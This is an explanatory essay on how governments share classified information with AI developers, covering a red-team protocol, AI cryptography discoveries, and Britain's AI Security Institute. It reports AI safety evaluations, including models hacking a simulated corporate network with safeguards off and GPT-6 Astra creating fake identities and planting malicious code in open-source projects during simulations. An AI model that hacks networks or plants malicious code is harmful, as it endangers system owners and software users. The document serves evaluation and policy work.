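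In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, had written it using public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had found his facts. The Atomic Energy Act prohibits disclosure of such data by anyone with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets courts issue injunctions.

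Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The magazine appealed, and in September, before the court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

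The government's claim over private work therefore rests on one provisional ruling by a trial judge. The Energy Department appears to have formally applied the label to privately developed information only once since then, in 2001, when it classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium developed by the Australian company Silex. Silex was already working with an American partner, and the decision did not lead to a court ruling on the government's claim.

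The *Progressive* case also shows how awkward such a dispute would be for a developer. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read the government's secret filings, but could not discuss the filings with the editors. The editors had refused clearances because the accompanying agreements would have restricted what they could publish. If X challenged NNSA over an answer from X's model, X's lawyers might be unable to ask its engineers whether the government's technical claims were correct.

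### A model that composes nuclear secrets

Neither case settled what happens when no person composed the information. Suppose a student asks X's model about the history of the atomic bomb, and the model adds a design detail that is still secret, although nobody gave it the detail and the student did not ask for it.

The answer is arguably Restricted Data because the statutory definition covers all data and makes no exception for machines. The detail would also be equally useful to a foreign weapons designer whether a person or a machine wrote it. The argument against is that nobody can obey such a rule, because neither X nor the student can recognise the detail as secret, and the model might have given ten other students ten different wrong versions. It is doubtful that a lucky guess counts as "data" when nobody in the conversation knows it is right.

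X and the student are unlikely to have committed a crime, because the Act's disclosure offences require intent or reason to believe that harm will follow. But if a tester from NNSA sees the answer and tells X that it is correct, she confirms a secret to uncleared people and gives X reason to believe that releasing the answer would be harmful. The Energy Department's general policy is that people with access to such information should not comment on its accuracy when it appears in public. But if she says nothing, the model may give the same answer to someone else.

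Someone could go further and argue that the weights themselves are Restricted Data, since anyone who has them can produce the answer. X's uncleared engineers could then not lawfully work on their own model. No agency appears to have publicly taken that position, and it would be hard to defend, because the government does not classify a physicist who could produce the same answer. X and NNSA cannot settle the law between themselves, but they can agree in advance how to isolate a suspicious answer without discussing whether it is right.

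### A protocol for the exercise

X and the laboratory could reduce most of these risks with a protocol that both sign before testing begins. It starts with a classification guide, in which an authorised official lists the classified facts and their levels. The guide should cover questions, answers, scores, logs and repairs. It should also limit the number of questions on any one subject, so that a log of individually unclassified entries does not become classified as a compilation. The full guide is likely to be classified, so X's engineers need an unclassified version. The guide will not cover unforeseen model behaviour, which is what red-teamers are trying to find.

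The work then takes place in two rooms with separate logs. In a classified room at the laboratory, two chemists and any cleared X staff question a copy of the model on an isolated system. In an ordinary room, the uncleared engineers use the commercial version with the third chemist's help. X still has to consider export law before it seats foreign persons in the ordinary room. When the chemists in the classified room find a failure, they write a harmless stand-in question that triggers the same weakness, and the engineers try to reproduce it. Notes can pass freely into the classified room, but anything taken out must first be reviewed.

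This separation can lead the engineers to repair the wrong fault, because a stand-in question may trigger a different fault from the original. The chemists must therefore repeat their original questions on the repaired model. The two groups also meet at lunch, where someone could disclose secrets in conversation.

A reviewer who knows the guide and has authority to apply it decides what may leave the classified room. She has to be on call throughout the exercise because the engineers can't wait days for an answer. If the two chemists each produce 30 exchanges an hour and she needs two minutes to review each one, she can review only half of the 360 exchanges they produce in a six-hour day. So she should review only the stand-ins and results that the engineers need.

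Independent human review is already a bottleneck in related work. Anthropic describes it as the limiting step on its public dashboard of software flaws found with its models, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws. A hurried reviewer may also judge each item separately and miss what the items reveal together. She can guard against this by keeping a list of everything she has released to X, including at earlier exercises.

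Anyone should be able to stop the work if a question goes beyond the guide or an answer seems to contain a secret. The chemist in the ordinary room must not explain why she has stopped, but stopping suggests that the last answer mattered, so she can add random stops to disguise the real ones. If she makes four real stops and 12 random ones, there is only a one-in-four chance that any given stop is real. This doesn't work if she looks alarmed only during the real stops. At ten minutes each, the random stops add two hours to the exercise.

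Both sides should settle the form of the unclassified result before the exercise, while neither knows how bad the news will be. A one-page form could give:

- the general subject and the seriousness of the failure;
- whether X's safeguards were on;
- at least one stand-in question;
- a recommended repair and a date for retesting.

The laboratory can still make the form useless by filling in every field as vaguely as the form permits, for instance with "chemistry" and "moderate". X can reduce that risk by first filling in a form with invented answers and asking its engineers what they would do with it. If they can't say, the form needs more detail.

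The protocol must also cover spillage. Whoever notices a secret in the ordinary room should stop work, isolate the device from the network and call a named contact without describing the secret. X then lists the places that may hold copies, the agency decides what to erase, and a security officer briefs the uncleared people who saw the information. Staff who try to fix the problem themselves can make it worse. An engineer who searches the company's email for a secret phrase puts the phrase into the search log, and one who deletes the file may destroy the record of who opened it. The hardest case is a log that has entered X's training data, because deleting it would not remove what a model had learned from it. X should therefore exclude the exercise accounts from training before the exercise begins.

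Finally, the terms on publication should give the agency a fixed period, such as 30 days, to review X's reports, and limit its objections to information the guide covers. If the agency missed the deadline, X could publish the report but would still have to leave out anything it knows to be classified, because a missed deadline does not declassify information. Cleared staff are also bound by their own agreements, which courts are more willing to enforce than they are to restrain people who never signed one. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the required review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book revealed secrets.

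X also needs proof of what it knew before the exercise, in case the agency later claims one of X's findings. It can write the findings down and publish a hash of the document, a short string computed from the text. Nobody can practically recover the text from the hash, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and check it against the published one. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these hashes for software flaws it has reported or plans to report. X should add random characters to the document before hashing it, because someone could otherwise guess a short finding and use the hash to confirm the guess. The hash shows only that the document existed when the hash was published, so X still needs records showing that its engineers worked without government information.

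### Findings that begin with the developer

A developer may also discover something that the government would like to keep secret. On 2 December 2026, after AI companies had disclosed discoveries to the government, NSA issued an advisory urging a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. In its announcement, NSA (2026) did not name the companies or the affected systems, or mention classification. NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies made that assessment with the companies, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

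If the companies made the discoveries on their own computers, without government information or funding, the executive order gave officials no basis for classifying them. Cryptology is one of the subjects the order lists, but the ownership condition still applies. NSA could classify its own list of the military systems a discovery endangered, but the company would remain free to publish its mathematics. Two House Democrats had asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Such a briefing would let officials discuss vulnerable systems but would not make the companies' research classified.

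A company that works closely with NSA may find it hard to keep its own research separate from the government's analysis. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed the request. If such a team received classified briefings, it would have trouble proving that its later discoveries did not draw on them. A company could protect its freedom to publish by keeping a second team that received no briefings, but the reported request would rule that out.

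News of a finding can spread quickly, as it did with Anthropic's cryptography research. The company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers on 30 November, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). The main result was a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind two standards designed to resist quantum computers. Researchers heard about it after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November, and three reviewers spoke to reporters before its release, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also mentions vague social media posts by employees.

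By the last weekend of November, people online were speculating that an AI company could break widely used encryption. The reviewers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said there had been "little reason to keep it secret for so long", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

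Murray has a point, although the two weeks gave outsiders time to check the papers. Anthropic could have announced early that the result threatened no system in use. That would have calmed the speculation but set an awkward precedent. If companies always reassured the public about harmless discoveries, people would take silence about a discovery as a sign that it was dangerous.

When a finding affects a particular system, a company can first tell the people who can repair it. Anthropic did this with an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company told HAWK's authors in June and notified NIST's public mailing list when it released the results. It also gave government and industry partners advance copies of the research.

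A more serious discovery may remain unpublished. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* cites a Financial Times report that NSA's request to the two companies followed a different finding from the one Anthropic published. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate danger.

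Outsiders tried to infer the finding from NSA's advice, much as someone might infer a model's weakness from how it was fixed. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter noted that NSA still recommended the newer, lattice-based methods, the kind that Anthropic had studied. He suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack older encryption, or that NSA was broadly concerned about the lattice result.

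The advice does not establish which guess is right, if either is. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA told operators to remove several older methods without saying that anyone had broken them. None of those methods was approved for national security systems anyway. A long list like this reveals less than an urgent warning about one method, but an operator who can't replace everything at once would like to know where to start.

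A thief could steal a company's discovery from its computers until the company publishes it or deletes the records. CBS News raised this risk for any new code-breaking algorithms that AI companies discover. If the discovery is not classified, the government cannot use the classification rules to require secure storage, but it can ask the company to move the work to an isolated system or require this in a contract. If the contract also gave the government ownership of the research, officials could classify the next discovery.

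## How Britain shares secrets with AI developers

An American developer may deal with NNSA about nuclear weapons, NSA about hacking and NIST's testing centre about unclassified tests. Britain has put much of this work in one body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber abilities and reports its findings to developers itself. Some of its staff are cleared to read secrets, but many are not. AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the goodwill of the companies, most of which are American.

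### A testing body inside government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of the government's science department. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. Because AISI is part of the government, an intelligence agency can show a secret to a suitably cleared AISI tester without first clearing a company.

Most of the testers don't need a high clearance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, and some jobs require no national security vetting, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Every recruit must pass a basic check of identity, employment history and criminal record. Jobs that need a higher clearance are exceptions, according to AISI's 2026 advertisement, *Expression of Interest*.

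The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advertises one of those exceptions, a job on the chemical and biological team. It requires Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to Top Secret material. The duties include testing how well classifiers withstand attack and serving as "a biosecurity resource for developers". Whoever holds the job could therefore read a secret assessment of a weapons programme and then advise a developer's uncleared engineers. Her advice could hint at what she has read, as the chemists' questions can in a joint exercise. But she works with developers regularly, so she should know which details their engineers can use.

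### What developers receive

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) methods during its first year. AISI designs the tests and drafts the report before it gets the model, so that it can report to the developer before release. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results lead to closer examination, which can take several weeks if outside experts have to question the model.

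The developer can receive feedback on specific attacks that its safeguards should stop. In return, AISI asks for a version of the model without the usual training to refuse, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and regular talks with the developer's own testers.

AISI does not reveal its full testing method to developers. It also seeks guarantees that they will not log its questions, which makes it harder for them to train on the test. But a company without logs cannot look up a failure itself and has to rely on the examples AISI sends. Within AISI, each testing group has a named list of members, and staff use code names for the main companies and for each pre-release test. These precautions protect commercial secrets as well as the government's.

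According to the same post, AISI was still working out how to disclose findings that might bear on national security. It does not appear to have published a procedure since, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer would receive the transcript of a serious chemical-weapons failure or only a warning about it.

AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the cyber security arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, have been clearer about reports from outside researchers who get round a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* relays their advice that such reports should be easy to track and reproduce. That would be a sensible minimum for AISI's own findings too.

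### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, a hacking test on a fictional research company's simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that NCSC helped review its defences. Each model started with access to the network but no password for the company's systems, and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the best-protected part of the network.

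Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

AISI also published the test's weaknesses. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and one of the Windows protections was disabled. A mistake in the router's settings let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could skip the outer machines it was supposed to break into first. Because AISI disclosed this mistake, anyone can take it into account when judging the result, whereas developers would probably never hear of a similar mistake in NSA's classified benchmark.

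Less is known about what OpenAI received. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model and that OpenAI had launched the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. The launch came about two weeks before AISI published the results. Neither organization appears to have said whether AISI gave OpenAI full records of the attacks or whether the results led to any of the safeguards.

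The government also used the results. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, saw them before publication, and NCSC issued advice alongside them. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He urged organisations to fix software flaws within hours and take unnecessary systems off the internet.

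Publishing the results may encourage attackers, but keeping them secret would not have protected anyone for long. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, and expected the downloadable models to have comparable hacking skills during 2027. Defenders need the warning before then. AISI had already published an uncomfortable result about GPT-6 Astra in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that, in simulations, the model created fake identities and slipped malicious code into open-source projects.

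### Clearances and residence

Britain classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. The UK government's *National security vetting* explains what each level of vetting allows, and AISI's careers page gives the usual residence requirements.

| Level | Access | Usual UK residence | Formal review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline standard (a check, not a clearance) | Official; Secret only exceptionally, under supervision and with written authorisation | No general minimum | None specified |
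| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to Secret; occasional supervised access to Top Secret | At least 2 years | After 10 years, or 7 for contractors without a site clearance |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to Top Secret | At least 10 years | After 7 years |

For Security Check (SC) clearance, officials check the applicant's criminal, financial and Security Service (MI5) records. For Developed Vetting (DV), they also review her finances in full, interview her at length and interview people who know her.

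The residence periods are guidelines. Investigators need enough records to judge someone, and records from years spent abroad are hard to get. Senedd Research's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) asks applicants for a public appointment about three years' residence, one more than AISI usually expects, but says a shorter stay does not necessarily rule anyone out.

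Citizenship still matters, particularly for DV. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, states that investigators may consider nationality and foreign connections, though "relatively few posts" are now reserved for British nationals. But AISI's advertisement for a chemical and biological job describes DV as largely restricted to British nationals. The Alan Turing Institute, a research body for data science and AI, asks applicants for another DV-level job for their current nationality, nationality at birth and any other they hold. Individual documents can also carry a restriction such as "UK EYES ONLY".

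Britain and the United States therefore differ most at the Secret level. A Canadian engineer who has lived in London for three years can apply for SC clearance if her job requires it. In San Francisco, she could get only an authorization for specified information, which would exclude intelligence.

As in the United States, individuals cannot apply for clearance on their own. According to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a sponsor must confirm that the person needs clearance, and the sponsor owns the clearance. Existing employees and contractors can appeal against a refusal, first to the organisation that made the decision and then to an independent panel, but job applicants without an offer cannot.

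### Company sites and part-time secondments

A company's site generally needs a Facility Security Clearance to hold classified material. The government uses a separate process to decide whether the company may sponsor its own staff for vetting. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) explains that assessors check whether the company looks after its cleared staff properly. Government Security Centres (2025) counted more than 700 sites with a clearance and 277 companies approved to sponsor vetting.

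The sponsorship rules favour companies that do a lot of classified work. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) requires a company to be registered in Britain, to have a contractual relationship with the British government or an international partner, and to have at least 20 vetted staff or expect to reach 20 within three years. Under the American rules, by contrast, companies must keep clearances to a minimum. If Developer X wanted only the eight cleared engineers in the earlier example, it would be 12 short of the British minimum, but the government body that needed the engineers' work could sponsor them instead.

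NCSC's Industry 100 scheme suits a company that can spare only a few people. Company staff join NCSC's teams for between one day a week and one day a month. Their employer keeps paying their salaries, and every participant needs SC clearance. NCSC reported in October 2025 that the scheme had 160 participants, 43 of them new that year, and had added expertise in AI. At those hours, 160 people do about as much work as eight to 32 full-time staff.

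A developer's engineer could use her days at NCSC to help write warnings that her colleagues can act on. Some participants already work on NCSC's system for sharing threat indicators. Because she would still work at her company, she would also know its current defences. A witness told Canada's parliament that staff from competing firms work alongside government officials in the scheme (openparliament.ca). Officials can therefore hear from several companies at once, but an AI developer might be reluctant to discuss a weakness in front of a rival.

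NCSC's hosts rated more than 80 per cent of participants "valuable" or better. This shows that the scheme helps NCSC, but there is no comparable published figure for their employers. Participants gain no right to take secrets back to their companies. NCSC has not announced that any frontier AI developer takes part.

### Secrets that cross the Atlantic

Britain and the United States exchange secrets under formal agreements, including a 1961 General Security Agreement that covers classified information in general and the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, which covers nuclear weapons. Under such agreements, the receiving government protects the information and does not pass it on without the other's consent. Companies don't acquire any right to it. A British clearance may be necessary for reading American material, but UK Security Vetting's guidance for existing clearance holders, *United Kingdom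 Security Vetting*, warns that foreign governments' information has its own controls.

Suppose NSA has a Secret report that someone is trying to recruit staff at X's London office. The office's security manager is an Indian citizen who has lived in Britain for six years and has SC clearance. NSA could send the report to NCSC, but NCSC would need NSA's permission to show it to her, and NSA might refuse because of her nationality. A cleared colleague in San Francisco could not email it to her either, because companies must send classified material abroad through channels both governments approve. An unclassified warning would usually reach her sooner.

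A British tester who is allowed to read an American finding may still not be free to share her own results. Suppose NNSA tells AISI in confidence that a developer's model gives dangerous help with one step of a nuclear project. If she tests that step and gets the same answer, telling the developer could reveal what NNSA said, so AISI should ask NNSA first. AISI would have a much better case for telling the developer on its own authority if a colleague who had not seen the American report found the problem independently. To preserve that option, AISI could keep some testers away from American findings and record what they discover, but it would then have fewer people to follow up NNSA's warning.

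If AISI has a Secret finding about X's model, there may be no one with British clearance to brief at X's headquarters in San Francisco. AISI could ask an American agency to brief a cleared employee there, but the agency would also have to agree that the employee needs the information. If X must repair a weakness quickly, AISI would do better to write an unclassified example that triggers it.

### Joint testing and the dispute over access

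The two institutes signed an agreement and began joint testing in 2024. In 2025, both worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the companies gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither institute appears to have published a joint test of a named model in 2026.

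In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official told Politico the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, but AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

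Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report of the request and a Telegraph report that the interruption had ended, so the actual interruption may have been longer. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government. But he warned that a country relying on "someone else's technology" could not assume any arrangement was permanent, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

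The White House was reasonably concerned that if a model can find flaws in American government systems, sharing it before anyone has repaired them adds some risk, even if the recipient is a close ally. But the delay also has disadvantages for Americans. AISI still publishes results, which NIST's centre has stopped doing, and its testers may find weaknesses that the American agencies miss. The two governments could shorten the delay by testing a model at the same time on isolated computers and keeping the results private until developers had repaired the worst flaws.

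### What other countries could copy

Any testing body could easily adopt some of AISI's habits: drafting its report before the model arrives, sending developers examples of failures, and publishing the test's mistakes along with its results. Publishing mistakes may be embarrassing, but none of these habits requires new laws.

The United States would find the personnel rules harder to copy. A presidential order sets the American citizenship rule for clearances, so a president could probably relax it at Secret level without Congress. But American officials would have to decide that residence and records give enough assurance, and no published comparison shows whether clearances based on residence lead to more leaks. An American version of Industry 100 would also have to deal with the federal conflict-of-interest rules on stock.

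AISI is independent of the industry partly because no major AI developer has a British owner (Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it). A damaging result about an American model is therefore unlikely to hurt a national champion. An American official who publishes the same result may face complaints from a company that employs thousands of voters and supplies the Pentagon. Britain also has less power to punish a developer by withholding contracts, which may make companies more willing to reveal their weaknesses.

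Smaller countries would struggle to build another AISI. AISI has a far bigger budget than even NIST's centre, and companies cooperate with it partly because its testers find problems worth knowing about. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If a developer gave all of them an unreleased model, each copy or account would add to the risk of theft, and the later testers would probably find fewer new problems.

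Other governments could rely on results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and concentrate on tests that need local knowledge, such as attacks on their own power grids. AISI announced agreements to collaborate with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June. The Australian agreement includes sharing research findings. AISI would still need the developer's consent to pass on confidential details of a model, and American consent to pass on anything that came from American classified information.
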